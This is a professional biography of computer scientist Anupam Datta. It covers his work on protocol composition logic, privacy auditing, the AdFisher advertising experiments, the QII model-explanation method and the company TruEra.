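# Anupam Datta: a professional biography

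## Security research at Stanford, 2000 to 2007

Anupam Datta is a computer scientist who works on the security, privacy and trustworthiness of software. He earned his doctorate at Stanford University with a thesis on network protocols, the fixed sequences of messages that computers exchange to establish something, such as a shared secret key. He then spent 15 years on the faculty of Carnegie Mellon University, where he studied privacy, discrimination and explanation in automated systems. In 2019 he, Will Uppington and Shayak Sen founded TruEra, which made software for testing and explaining AI models. He joined the data company Snowflake in 2024, when it bought TruEra's platform.

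Datta's later work concerns machine-learning models, whose behaviour comes from patterns in examples (their training data) rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A language model is a machine-learning model that produces text. An AI agent uses a language model to plan steps and carry them out with tools such as a search engine or a database. A system is a black box when people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot see or understand its inner workings. Datta uses "accountability" to mean the ability to detect that a system broke a rule on privacy, fairness or security, and to explain why.

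Datta received a B.Tech. in computer science from the Indian Institute of Technology in Kharagpur in 2000. At Stanford he completed a master's degree in 2002 and a Ph.D. in 2005 under John Mitchell, who was his co-author again in the 2020s. He stayed as a postdoctoral researcher until April 2007, when he joined Carnegie Mellon. In his dissertation, Datta (2005) studied how to prove a complex protocol secure by combining separate proofs about its parts, and when a proof in a simplified, symbolic model also holds in the standard model of cryptography.

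### Proving protocols by parts

Two protocols that are each secure can fail when the same people run both. Suppose Alice checks that she is talking to Bob by sending him a random number and asking him to sign it digitally. Only the holder of Bob's private key can produce the signature, and anyone can check it with his public key. This works on its own, but not if Bob uses the same key in another protocol, in which he signs every message he receives as a receipt. An attacker who wants to impersonate Bob can send him Alice's number, get it back signed as a receipt, and pass the signature to Alice. She then believes that Bob answered her, even though he has never heard of her.

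Guttman notes in *Cryptographic Protocol Composition via the Authentication Tests* that for every protocol there are others that undermine its goals when combined with it. Real systems can rarely avoid such combinations. In *A derivation system and compositional logic for security protocols*, Datta, Derek and colleagues (2005) point to Internet Key Exchange (IKE), which offers three kinds of authentication in several modes, and to old versions of the web-security protocol SSL that run alongside new ones.

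The Stanford group's answer was Protocol Composition Logic (PCL), a logic for proving a protocol secure by combining separate proofs about its parts. Datta did not start the logic; the earliest paper listed in Stanford Security Lab's *Protocol Composition Logic (PCL)* is from 2001, by Durgin, Mitchell and Dusko Pavlovic, and Datta's name first appears in 2002. Ante Derek, his co-author on most of the central papers, wrote his own Stanford thesis on PCL, *Formal Analysis of Security Protocols* (2006). In lecture slides titled *Protocol composition logic*, Mitchell names 15 collaborators.

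The basic statement in PCL has the form

φ [P]<sub>A</sub> ψ

and means that if φ is true before Alice carries out the steps P, then ψ is true afterwards. For example, φ might be "Alice knows Bob's public key", P might be "receive a message and check Bob's signature on it", and ψ might be "Bob sent the signed message". Two statements chain when the end of one matches the start of the next: from φ [P]<sub>A</sub> ψ and ψ [P′]<sub>A</sub> θ it follows that φ [PP′]<sub>A</sub> θ.

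The conclusion ψ has to hold whatever an attacker does in the meantime. The attacker controls the whole network and can read, delete and inject messages, take them apart, and encrypt or decrypt with any key they hold. A proof in PCL nevertheless mentions no attacks. Alice reasons from her own actions and from what honest participants do, where "honest" means only that a participant performs the steps of the protocol and no others. The attacker appears only in the proof that the logic is sound, which shows that every statement provable in PCL is true in every run of the protocol, with any number of participants.

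The analyst states facts about honest participants as invariants, statements that hold throughout every run. To prove one, the analyst divides each participant's program at the points where it waits for a message, then shows that the statement is true at the start and that every piece preserves it. By Mitchell's count, a typical protocol has two or three roles with one to three waiting points each, so a small number of checks covers an unlimited number of sessions.

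Datta and colleagues distinguish two demands on a combined protocol. The first is that it should have the security properties of both parts, which the chaining rule handles. The second is that neither part should undermine the other's guarantees, a demand that was not met in the example of Bob's receipts. The composition theorem uses invariants to address this second demand. Let Γ be the invariants that the proof of protocol Q₁ relies on, and Ψ the security property that follows from them. If Q₂ also satisfies Γ, then Ψ still holds when Q₁ and Q₂ run together. The only new proof needed is that Q₂ satisfies Γ.

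### The challenge-response example

The group's standard example is a more careful version of Alice's check on Bob. Alice sends a fresh random number m. Bob replies with his own fresh random number n and his signature on four items: a label that marks the message as a response, m, n and Alice's name. Alice finishes by sending her signature on a different label, the two numbers and Bob's name. When Bob's reply arrives, Alice can reason as follows.

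1. She has checked a signature of Bob's on a message that contains m. This rests on her record of her own actions, and on her having Bob's genuine public key.
2. Bob produced that signature. Here she assumes that nobody can forge signatures, and that Bob is honest and so has not given away his private key.
3. Bob signed after she created m. This step needs m to be fresh: nobody could have guessed the number, so nobody could have signed it before it existed.
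4. Bob was answering her, and had received m before he signed. This uses an invariant, that an honest participant signs a message of this form only as a responder, and only after receiving the number in it.

If Bob signed receipts, the first three steps would still hold but the fourth would fail, because an attacker could send him the whole labelled message and ask for a receipt. The composition theorem therefore does not apply to that pair of protocols. Datta and colleagues also explain that without Alice's name inside the signature, someone between the two could pass off a reply meant for one person as a reply to another.

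The same example shows how a proof can be reused. In Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which uses arithmetic modulo a large prime, Alice picks a secret number a and sends g<sup>a</sup>, Bob picks b and sends g<sup>b</sup>, and both can compute g<sup>ab</sup>, which an eavesdropper cannot. They now share a secret, but neither knows with whom. Challenge-response establishes identity but does not create a shared secret. Replacing m with g<sup>a</sup> and n with g<sup>b</sup> in challenge-response gives the international standard ISO-9798-3. The authentication proof requires m to be fresh, and Alice's Diffie–Hellman step meets this requirement because it ends with a fresh g<sup>a</sup>. Each protocol also preserves the other's invariants, so the standard has the secrecy of Diffie–Hellman and the authentication of challenge-response.

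Datta's thesis paired PCL with a system for building protocols from components. In the 2005 journal paper, Datta and colleagues used this system to derive a family of key exchange protocols, including the core of IKE, from two components. They used one composition operation, three transformations (such as moving data to an earlier message) and seven refinements (such as adding the recipient's name to a signature). The logic did not yet cover the whole system, as the thesis has proof methods only for composition and one class of refinements.

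Some of the published proofs also had gaps. Cremers (2007), in *On the Protocol Composition Logic PCL*, found one in the challenge-response proof that Datta, Derek, Mitchell and Arnab Roy had published that year. Their invariant said that if a session sends a message containing Bob's signature on m, it must have generated m or received m by itself as an earlier message. But Bob accepts whatever arrives in place of a random number. If an attacker sends him one of his own old signatures, he will sign and send it, and his message will contain his signature on an m that this session neither generated nor received by itself. The invariant is therefore false, and the proof that used it fails. The counterexample is not an attack on the protocol, and Cremers proposed a modest repair, which gives each variable a type so that a signature cannot stand in for a random number.

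PCL also had deeper gaps. It had no rule for inferring, from a step Bob carried out after a wait in his program, that he had carried out the steps before the wait. The basic version could prove that a partner existed only if the protocol used signatures, which excluded many key exchange protocols. It also did not capture the equation g<sup>ab</sup> = g<sup>ba</sup>, on which Diffie–Hellman depends. Cremers, who thanked Datta, Mitchell and Roy for discussions, suggested repairs for most of these problems but thought that public-key encryption would need substantial additions to the logic. Four years later, in *Protocol Composition Logic*, Datta, Mitchell and colleagues (2011) presented a revised version of the logic, with a new semantics and a system of subtypes.

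### Computational soundness

PCL began as a symbolic logic, in which messages are formal expressions and the attacker may apply only a fixed list of operations to them. In the standard model of cryptography, messages are strings of bits and the attacker may run any efficient program. A protocol is secure in that model if the chance of a successful attack becomes negligible as keys get longer. A symbolic proof could miss an attack that works on the bits, such as altering an encrypted message without decrypting it.

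A computational soundness theorem states when a symbolic proof also holds against the stronger attacker. Datta proved such a theorem for Computational PCL, a variant that keeps much the same form as the original logic but changes its meaning. "φ implies ψ" becomes a statement about conditional probability, roughly how likely ψ is given φ, and the terms for secrecy are redefined. An analyst can then write a short proof in the logic and obtain the same guarantee as a conventional cryptographic proof. The theorem covers only a certain class of properties and protocols.

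The thesis ends with a different approach to composition, in which a protocol counts as secure if it behaves like an ideal protocol that is secure by construction. Datta proved that three of the cryptographic definitions of this kind (universal composability, black-box simulatability and process observational equivalence) express the same properties, under reasonable assumptions about how messages travel.

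A negligible chance of attack for long enough keys does not tell an engineer how long the keys should be. Datta came back to this at Carnegie Mellon, with Mitchell, Roy, Joseph Halpern and Shayak Sen. In *A Symbolic Logic with Concrete Bounds for Cryptographic Protocols* (2015), Datta, Halpern and colleagues attach a number to each statement. They write

B<sup>ε</sup>(φ)

for the claim that φ holds with probability at least 1 − ε(η, t), where η sets the length of keys and random numbers and t is the attacker's running time. In the challenge-response proof, error enters at the steps that depend on cryptography. The signature step carries the chance that an attacker forges a signature after seeing q genuine ones. The freshness step carries the chance that an attacker can tell the output of Alice's random number generator from true randomness. The proof rules combine these into a bound on the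 final claim, which an engineer can use to choose a key length. The price is a narrower range of properties. The logic can show that something bad does not happen within the time limit, but not that something good eventually will.

### Standards and vulnerabilities

The group applied PCL to widely used protocols. In 2005, Datta, Derek, He, Mitchell and Sundararajan published proofs of authentication and secrecy for TLS, which protects web connections, and IEEE 802.11i, which protects Wi-Fi. Roy, Datta and others proved the same properties for Kerberos, a system for logging in to networks, and for IKEv2. They also found a deficiency in a variant of Kerberos that uses Diffie–Hellman.

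The TLS and 802.11i proofs needed extra axioms for keyed hashes, short codes that only holders of a shared key can compute. Cremers showed that one of these axioms is false. Under this axiom, if someone receives a hash, whoever computed it must have sent it in that form. In his counterexample, Alice computes a hash and sends it encrypted, and Bob decrypts it and sends it back unencrypted. Alice then receives the unencrypted hash even though she is the only person able to compute it and never sent it in that form.

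According to the Stanford Security Lab, PCL and a companion method, model checking (an automated search through the states a protocol can reach), identified serious vulnerabilities in 802.11i and in GDOI, a standard for giving keys to groups, and both standards bodies adopted the suggested fixes. According to Mitchell's slides, model checking found the errors in 802.11i. Researchers then used PCL to prove the improved version correct. Meadows and Pavlovic found the GDOI flaw and devised its fix in 2004, in work that Datta did not co-author.

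The 2001 paper by Durgin, Mitchell and Pavlovic analysed an older vulnerability in the Needham–Schroeder protocol, which Gavin Lowe found nearly twenty years after the protocol appeared. In this protocol, Alice encrypts a random number and her name with Bob's public key, so that only Bob can read them. Bob returns her number with one of his own, encrypted for Alice, and she sends his number back encrypted for him. The attack begins when Alice starts an ordinary session with Mallory, who is dishonest. Mallory decrypts her first message, encrypts it again for Bob and sends it to him. Bob thinks that Alice has contacted him and replies with the two numbers, encrypted for her. Mallory cannot read this reply but forwards it to Alice, who thinks Mallory wrote it and returns Bob's number encrypted for Mallory. Mallory then uses that number to complete the exchange with Bob in Alice's name.

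Lowe corrected the protocol by putting Bob's name inside Bob's encrypted reply. Alice expects a reply from Mallory, so she stops when she finds Bob's name in the message. Durgin, Mitchell and Pavlovic proved the corrected protocol secure.

### Contextual integrity

While still at Stanford, Datta began to apply logic to personal information, starting from contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum of New York University. It holds that privacy means information flowing according to the norms of the setting in which it was shared. *The Logic of Privacy*, a press article about the Stanford work, gives the example of a psychiatrist who tells a patient's personnel department about a consultation. The patient shared the facts with the psychiatrist willingly, but passing them to the personnel department violates the norms of the consultation. The report of the *2019 Symposium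 on Contextual Integrity* (2019) lists five things that define a norm: the subject of the information, its sender, its recipient, its type, and the terms on which it is shared.

In *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2006), Barth, Datta, Mitchell and Nissenbaum expressed part of this theory in temporal logic, which has operators for "at some earlier time" and "at some later time". Existing languages for access control and privacy policies paid less attention to whom information is about, how it travels, and what people did before or must do afterwards. The framework uses positive norms to describe allowed flows of information and negative norms to describe prohibited ones. Barth and colleagues found that it could express many of the privacy notions in three American laws: HIPAA on health, COPPA on children's data online and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act on finance.

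A medical example shows why privacy rules need to specify the type of information as well as the people involved. HIPAA generally gives patients a right to see their health records, but psychiatrists who keep separate psychotherapy notes may refuse to show them to the patient, as Donna Vanderpool, a risk manager, explains in an article that Dissent (2008) excerpts in *Do Patients Have Access to Therapy or Personal Notes*. In both cases, the psychiatrist is the sender and the patient is both the recipient and the person the information is about, so a rule based only on those roles could not distinguish between them.

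Time matters in the financial law. Banks that share a customer's non-public information with unaffiliated companies must notify the customer, but Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, point out that the notice may come before or after the sharing. In temporal logic the rule reads, in outline:

always (share → (notified earlier ∨ notify later))

If a bank shares a customer's information before sending the required notice, its records at that moment can show only that it owes the notice and still has time to send it, so they cannot establish whether the bank has complied.

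## Carnegie Mellon and the auditing of privacy and advertising, 2007 to 2015

Datta began at Carnegie Mellon on the research faculty. By 2012 he was an assistant research professor in CyLab, the university's security and privacy institute, and in electrical and computer engineering, with a courtesy appointment in computer science. He had also moved to the Silicon Valley campus, according to SoS-VO's *Anupam Datta & Team*, a page on a website for security researchers. The page is undated, but it describes Jeannette Wing as head of computer science after her time at the National Science Foundation, a role she held between 2010 and 2012, according to her Columbia University CV.

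Datta still had the research title when he became program co-chair of the IEEE Computer Security Foundations Symposium for 2013–14 (SoS-VO, *Compositional Security*). By May 2014 he was an associate professor of computer science and of electrical and computer engineering (Carnegie Mellon University, *Carnegie Mellon, Microsoft Research Automate Privacy Compliance for Big Data Systems*, 2014). According to an undated profile in The Conversation, he had tenure.

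He also directed the Accountable Systems Lab, which aimed to make complex systems accountable for their behaviour. Around 2018 the lab had four doctoral students, including Shayak Sen, and two postdoctoral researchers, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Accountable Systems Lab*. Among its former doctoral students, Jeremiah Blocki had gone to Purdue, Arunesh Sinha to the University of Michigan, and Michael Tschantz to the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley. Divya Sharma had joined Google, Amit Datta had joined Snap, and Jason Franklin had joined the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Most of the former postdocs had academic posts.

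### From preventing violations to detecting them

Access control, the usual way to protect data, decides whether to grant a request at the moment it is made. But as Datta, Blocki and colleagues point out in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, privacy rules often depend on things that software cannot know at that moment, such as what someone will do later (as with the bank that still has time to send its notice), why they want the information, or what they believe. For example, HIPAA allows a hospital to give police information about a patient who has died if it suspects that the death resulted from a crime. Software can check that the patient has died and that the recipient is a police officer, but not whether the hospital has that suspicion.

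Datta's group therefore turned to audits, which examine records after the event. Their first audit algorithm, called reduce, works with incomplete records. It treats each basic fact in a rule as true, false or unknown, checks as much of the rule as it can, and returns a shorter rule containing the unchecked part. In the bank's case, the shorter rule would be "send the notice". When the log grows, the algorithm runs again on the shorter rule. Datta and colleagues used it to check simulated hospital logs against the whole HIPAA Privacy Rule.

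People still have to check some conditions, such as the hospital's suspicion, however long the log grows. Auditors cannot examine every case, so the group's second algorithm, Regret Minimizing Audits, recommends how many cases of each kind to inspect and how often. It learns from earlier rounds of auditing and accounts for the audit budget and the losses from violations. Datta also led a project, described in SHARPS's *Audit*, on how healthcare organisations should spend their budgets on audits and punishments.

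Purpose was harder to define, because a doctor makes the same request whether opening a record to treat a patient or out of curiosity. Datta worked on this problem with Tschantz and Wing. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) proposes that an action is for a purpose if the person chose it while planning how to achieve that purpose. An auditor can then ask whether opening the record made sense as part of a plan to treat the patient.

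### Checking Bing's code against its privacy policy

In 2014 Datta, Sen and researchers at Microsoft reported a system that checked the code behind Bing, Microsoft's search engine, for compliance with privacy policy. Companies mostly did such checks by hand. Lawyers wrote the policy, reviewers called privacy champions interpreted it for each product, developers wrote the code, and auditors later asked the developers whether the code still complied. A single step could take weeks, according to *Bootstrapping Privacy Compliance in Big Data Systems*.

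Their main example is a promise not to use full IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet, for advertising. An advertising program might want the address to estimate where a user is. It can keep the promise by dropping the last part of the address, which barely affects the estimate. In Legalease, the policy language that the team designed, the rule is:

```
DENY DataType IPAddress
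     UseForPurpose Advertising
EXCEPT
     ALLOW DataType IPAddress:Truncated
```

Rules can also refer to where data is stored and who has access to it. Exceptions can have their own exceptions. For example, a company could allow the use of full IP addresses to detect abuse, except in combination with account information. Each exception changes only the clause directly around it, so a lawyer can add one without affecting the rest of the policy.

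Sen and colleagues tested Legalease on 12 Microsoft employees, mostly privacy champions with little programming experience. The participants spent an average of 2.4 minutes with a one-page guide, then took about 14 minutes to translate nine policy clauses. Their answers averaged 4.65 out of 5 for correctness. Legalease is simpler than the temporal logic of Datta's earlier privacy work, but it cannot express most rules about what must happen before or after a disclosure.

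The system can apply a rule about IP addresses only if the columns containing them are labeled as such, whatever developers have named those columns. A second component, Grok, supplied these labels. Microsoft Research had already built Grok, and Bing had adopted it the year before, but writing policies for it was cumbersome. Legalease resulted from Sen's internship at Microsoft and the collaboration with Carnegie Mellon that followed.

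Grok first guesses what a column contains from its name. This produces mistakes when, for example, a column called "emailResponseRate" contains a number, not an email address. One person spent a week writing patterns and exceptions to catch such cases. Grok then follows the data through the code. If a program computes one column from another, the label carries over, and if the program applies a function called "Encrypt" to an IP address, the new label becomes "encrypted IP address". In ordinary software, this method can end up labelling almost everything sensitive. Bing's data programs were easier to analyse because they worked on tables and had no shared memory through which data could pass unseen.

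Finally, the team asked developers to confirm the labels that would spread furthest. Twelve developer teams checked an average of 18 items each, which was enough to give 60% of the data reliable labels. The checker could then compare the labels with the policy. If a full IP address reached an advertising program, even through several other programs, the checker reported a possible violation for a person to examine.

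The system ran every day on about 77,000 data-processing jobs, with 1.1 million unique lines of code, of which 21% changed from one day to the next. Building the map of data flows took 20 minutes, and labelling it and checking the policy took another 10. Five people had set up the system. *Privacy through Accountability*, a set of lecture slides by Datta, describes the nightly process as starting with more than 25 million files and ending with a little over 1,000 items for people to audit.

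Sen and colleagues could not measure how many violations the system missed, because nobody knew the correct label for every column. A developer could also mislead it with false names, and it could not detect when someone might infer sensitive facts from harmless data. The system also did not settle the question of purpose, because Grok inferred a program's purpose from the team that ran it. A program run by the abuse-detection team, for example, counted as abuse detection.

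Datta writes on his Carnegie Mellon web page that Microsoft developed the work further and that it became "a key foundation" of the company's tools for complying with GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

### AdFisher

At Bing, the auditors could read the code. Datta calls this internal oversight, as opposed to external oversight, in which the auditor must treat the system as a black box. His example of external oversight is AdFisher, a tool for running experiments on online advertising. Datta, Tschantz and Datta used it in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2015) to study Google's Ad Settings, a page that let users see and edit what Google had inferred about their interests and demographics.

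The best-known experiment tested whether the gender on that page affected the ads that job-seekers saw. It had four steps.

1. AdFisher started 1,000 fresh Firefox browsers, in 100 blocks of ten. In each block it randomly assigned half the browsers to set their gender to female and half to male.
2. Every browser visited the same 100 employment websites and then collected Google's ads from the *Times of India* news site.
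3. AdFisher used the ads from 900 browsers to train a classifier, a model that sorts items into groups, to predict a browser's gender setting from its ads.
4. The classifier made predictions for the other 100 browsers. It was right for 93% of them, when guessing would give about 50%.

The last step used new browsers because a classifier that searches through thousands of ads will always find some pattern in its training data, even if only by chance. To check that 93% was not luck, AdFisher ran a permutation test. If gender had no effect on the ads, the labels "female" and "male" would be arbitrary, and shuffling them among the 100 browsers should often give a score just as high. The test computes

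p = (shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (all shuffles)

AdFisher shuffled the labels at random a million times and found p below 0.00005, after a correction for running several gender experiments. It shuffled only within blocks of browsers that had run simultaneously, because the available ads changed over time. Unlike many standard tests, the permutation test does not assume that one browser's ads have no effect on another's. That assumption was unlikely to hold here, since all the browsers drew on the same advertisers' budgets.

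The difference came mainly from two ads for one career coaching service, which promoted executive jobs paying over $200,000. Google showed them 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group. The more common ad reached 402 of the 500 browsers in the male group and 60 of the 500 in the female group.

This was the only one of five gender experiments to find a significant difference:

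| Month (2014) | Sites visited first | Ads collected from | Classifier accuracy | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Employment | *Times of India* | 93% | Yes |
| May | None | *Times of India* | 48% | No |
| July | Employment | *Times of India* | 55% | No |
| July | Employment | *Guardian* | 57% | No |
| July | Employment and ten most popular US sites | *Times of India* | 56% | No |

When Datta and colleagues repeated the original experiment in July, the coaching ads appeared only 48 times, compared with 2,170 in May. All 48 were shown to male browsers, but that was too few for a significant result. The study therefore shows that the difference occurred, but not that it was common or lasting.

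The evidence that Ad Settings was opaque was more consistent. In one experiment, 500 browsers visited websites about substance abuse while 500 others did nothing. About 16% of the ads then shown to the first group were for a rehabilitation centre called Watershed, and none of the second group's were. Yet Ad Settings listed no interests for any browser. The ads also differed significantly in three variations of the experiment. Browsers that had visited websites about disability received ads for mobility equipment, but the interests listed in Ad Settings had no direct connection with disability. Similar tests for infertility, mental disorders and adult websites showed no significant effect on the ads.

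The browsers had visited Watershed's site, so Datta and colleagues suspected remarketing, in which advertisers pay to reach people who have already visited their sites. They believed the ads violated Google's ban on remarketing based on health information. They did not claim that Google itself had broken its policies, and thought it more likely that the company had "lost control over its massive, automated advertising system".

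Ad Settings gave users some control. Browsers that visited dating sites and then removed dating from their listed interests received 34 ads containing dating-related words, compared with 109 for browsers that visited the sites but kept the interest.

### Who was responsible?

AdFisher could show that the gender setting changed the ads, but not who or what was responsible. Google, the advertiser, rival advertisers or the clicks of other users could all have produced the difference. Datta stressed this uncertainty when Carnegie Mellon publicised the study in July 2015. In *Questioning the Fairness of Targeting Ads Online* (Spice, 2015), he said the gender result "just came out of the blue" and called for oversight of such black-box systems. He was then working with Microsoft Research to study its advertising system from the inside.

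The researchers had shown discrimination in the sense that gender caused different treatment, but thought that no experiment could show that the treatment was unjust. They personally believed it was unjust, even if an algorithm had simply learned that men were more likely to click, because encouraging men more than women to seek highly paid jobs could widen the pay gap.

A few weeks before the university's announcement, the researchers noticed a change relevant to the opacity finding: Google had begun to highlight in Ad Settings that the tool did not cover remarketing. On the gender result, Google suggested that other advertisers might have outbid the coaching service to reach women. The service, the Barrett Group, denied targeting by gender and said it had sought experienced, well-paid executives over 45. *Discrimination in Online Advertising* (Datta, Datta and colleagues, 2018) reports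 both responses, which come from interviews that Todd conducted in 2015. The paper, by the AdFisher researchers and two colleagues from the University of California, Berkeley, examines the possible causes and their legal consequences.

Google's explanation is plausible because it sold advertising space by auction. If the Barrett Group bid the same amount for everyone while other companies bid more to reach women, its ads would go mostly to men, even though it didn't intend that. The same could happen if advertisers paid for each click and men clicked on an ad more often, because a system that maximises revenue would learn to show it to men.

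The Barrett Group's account does not fully explain the result. Targeting well-paid executives would normally favour men, because most such executives are men. But the simulated users had identical browsing histories, so Google had no basis other than gender for judging one group older or richer than the other. If correlations with age or income were responsible, Google must have learned them from real people and applied them to the simulated users.

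Datta and colleagues also found that Google's system let advertisers deliberately target job ads by gender. They then placed a housing ad aimed at interests more common among men, without selecting gender. Google showed it over 23,000 times in about a day, 75% of them to men. These findings did not show whether the Barrett Group had targeted its ads in either way.

They concluded that neither company was likely to be liable under Title VII, the American law against employment discrimination. Its ban on job ads that indicate a preference for one sex covers employers, employment agencies and certain labour bodies, and a coaching service and a general advertising platform are probably none of these. The Fair Housing Act has a similar ban that applies to anyone, so a platform that steered housing ads away from women would be at greater risk of liability.

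Both laws concern ads that "indicate" a preference, which makes them hard to apply when people cannot see the ads a platform withholds from them. Datta and colleagues respond by comparing this practice to the separate job columns for men and women that newspapers could no longer print. Anyone could read both columns, so they argue that it would be odd to ban them but permit hidden sorting that keeps women from seeing an ad at all.

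A platform could also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for content that others create. Courts have applied it to Craigslist, which let users post their own housing ads, but not to a flatmate-matching site that required users to state their sex and sexual orientation. Datta and colleagues argue that a platform likewise loses protection if it directs ads towards or away from a protected group without the advertiser's instruction. A platform's liability for a housing ad could therefore depend on who chose the audience, which researchers cannot learn from an experiment like AdFisher's.

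## Explaining model decisions and founding TruEra, 2015 to 2022

AdFisher showed that a gender setting changed the ads people saw, but researchers could control only part of what Google's system took into account. Around 2015 Datta and Sen turned to what an auditor could learn with fuller access. *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016), which they wrote with Zick, describes a method called Quantitative Input Influence (QII) that measures how much an input affects a model's decisions by replacing that input with random values. The method treats the model as a black box, but assumes that the auditor can run it on any input and has the data it works on.

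### Measuring influence

The paper's main example is a moving company that uses a model to choose whom to hire. The model's inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, and in the company's data men can lift more. Gender would therefore correlate with hiring even if the model used only lifting ability. Whether the model uses gender or only lifting ability matters in American law, because the company could defend a lifting test as a business necessity.

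To tell the two cases apart, an analyst replaces every woman's recorded gender with a random value and runs the model again. If it still approves 20% of the women, gender did not cause their low approval rate. If randomising lifting ability raises the rate, lifting ability did. In general,

influence(S) = Q(X) − Q(X with S randomised)

where X is the real data, S is a set of inputs, and Q is whatever the analyst wants to explain. Q might be one person's chance of approval, the approval rate of a group, or the gap between two groups. The random values come from the same data but are independent of each person's other inputs, which breaks the correlation between gender and lifting ability. If a model ignores gender, randomising it changes nothing and its influence is exactly zero.

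However, randomising one input at a time can miss influence. Suppose a lender approves anyone who owns a home or has a steady job. Half of all applicants own a home, half have a steady job, and the two are independent. If an applicant has both, randomising home ownership changes nothing because she still has the job, and randomising the job changes nothing because she still has the home. Each input on its own therefore has zero influence. But if the analyst randomises both, the applicant ends up with neither with probability 1/4, so her chance of approval falls from 1 to 3/4.

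Datta and his co-authors divide this joint influence of 1/4 with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each contributor adds over all orders of joining:

| Order of randomising | Home adds | Job adds |
|---|---|---|
| Home, then job | 0 | 1/4 |
| Job, then home | 1/4 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1/8 | 1/8 |

They chose this rule because it is the only one that gives equal shares to inputs with the same effects, makes the shares add up to the joint influence, and gives an input a larger share in cases where it adds more. In Carnegie Mellon's announcement, *Transparency reports make AI decision-making accountable* (2016), Zick compared inputs to states in an American presidential election, where California and Texas have influence because they have many voters, and Pennsylvania and Ohio because they often swing the result.

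Thirteen inputs can be ordered in over six billion ways, so the program samples the orders at random. On an ordinary computer, explaining one decision took 7 to 10 seconds for three of the four model types the researchers tried, and 42 minutes for the fourth.

### Testing QII on income and arrests

The researchers trained models on two sets of data. One, from the US census, describes about 31,000 people and whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. The other comes from a survey of young Americans and includes whether they have ever been arrested. For each type of model, the researchers trained one version with gender as an input and one without it. These are the results for logistic regression, a standard model that estimates a probability from a weighted sum of inputs:

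| Prediction | Measure of gender's role | Gender supplied | Gender withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Correlation with prediction | 0.218 | 0.215 |
| Income | QII | 0.036 | 0 |
| Arrest | Correlation with prediction | 0.265 | 0.253 |
| Arrest | QII | 0.135 | 0 |

The zeros follow from the definition of QII, since a model's output cannot depend on an input it never receives. The more informative result is that the correlations hardly moved, so an auditor who relied on them could not have told which models used gender.

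For more than half of the 19,537 people examined in the income data, no single input had any influence on the prediction, so the researchers used Shapley values to explain individual cases. The model predicted a low income for "Mr. X", a 23-year-old from Vietnam, even though he had capital gains of over $14,000 and only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 had low incomes. His marital status, family relationship and education counted most against him, although he might have suspected his ethnicity or country of origin. The model for the arrest data predicted an arrest for "Mr. Z", who had no history of smoking or drug use. The most influential inputs were his race, birth year and gender. Both models were demonstrations, and nobody used them to make decisions.

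Because publishing such measurements could reveal something about the people in the data, Datta and colleagues added random noise to hide any one person's contribution. The noise was negligible for most measures, but the gap between groups needed more of it when one group was small. In the income data, the noise would almost never spoil the result for the 10,771 women, but it would do so 13% of the time for the 271 people whose race was listed as "Other".

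### SHAP and the case against Shapley explanations

A year later, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which became a popular open-source tool for explaining models. The paper lists QII among three earlier methods based on Shapley values. It describes QII's sampling procedure, which Datta's group developed independently, as nearly identical to one by Štrumbelj and Kononenko. TruEra later advertised, correctly, that its founders' method was older than SHAP (TruEra's *Limiting yourself to OSS SHAP for ML Observability?*), but Štrumbelj and Kononenko had published theirs earlier still, in 2014.

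SHAP's definition fills in the inputs left out of a set with values that are likely given the person's other inputs, which preserves the correlations between inputs, whereas QII is designed to break those correlations. The difference is often smaller in practice, because the general-purpose version of SHAP assumes that inputs are independent and so computes something close to QII.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that both choices cause problems. If a method preserves correlations, it can credit an input the model never uses. At the moving company, gender could get a share of the influence merely because it helps predict lifting ability. Adding a duplicate of one input to those being explained can also change the shares of all the others.

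A method that breaks correlations between inputs tests the model on cases that could not exist. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model whose third input is always the product of the first two. A real case might be (2, 3, 6), but randomising the third input could produce (2, 3, 10). No such case appeared in training, so the model's answer may be arbitrary, yet it affects the explanation. A dishonest developer could exploit this. Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated in realistic cases but behaved differently in the unrealistic ones that SHAP generates, so the explanations made the models look fair.

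Shapley values can also mislead someone who wants to know what to change. Suppose a model's score is 2 − (x − 1)², where x averages 0 across applicants with a standard deviation of 1. The average score is then 0. An applicant with x = 1 scores 2, so x gets a Shapley value of +2. She might conclude that a higher x would help her, but 2 is already the highest possible score.

Cickovic and Serafino (2026), in *Explainability in machine learning*, measured how correlation between inputs affects SHAP and three other explanation methods. The two Bank of England researchers generated artificial data with 50 inputs whose true importance they knew, trained four kinds of model, and repeated the experiment 500 times. The methods ranked independent inputs almost perfectly. With mild correlations (typically about 0.2), the median agreement with the true ranking fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 is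 perfect. These lower scores do not show that the explanations misdescribed the models, because the true ranking came from the process that generated the data. A model trained on correlated inputs may itself rely on the wrong ones, and a method that correctly reported this would still have scored badly.

The best method may therefore depend on its purpose. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), breaking correlations worked better for finding changes that would alter a model's prediction, while preserving them worked better for discovering which genes mattered in biological data, at least when the model used only a few genes. An auditor who asks whether a model used gender is asking about the model, which favours QII's approach.

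Datta and Divya Gopinath, a research engineer at TruEra, wrote *Machine Learning Models Require the Right Explanation Framework*, an essay now published by Snowflake. They argue that an explanation should reflect how much an input influences the outcome, capture causes, answer a range of questions, and be accurate. They defend breaking correlations by comparing it to disabling a gene in genetics research to see what the gene does. The comparison shows why correlations are a poor guide to causes, but it does not address the objection about impossible cases.

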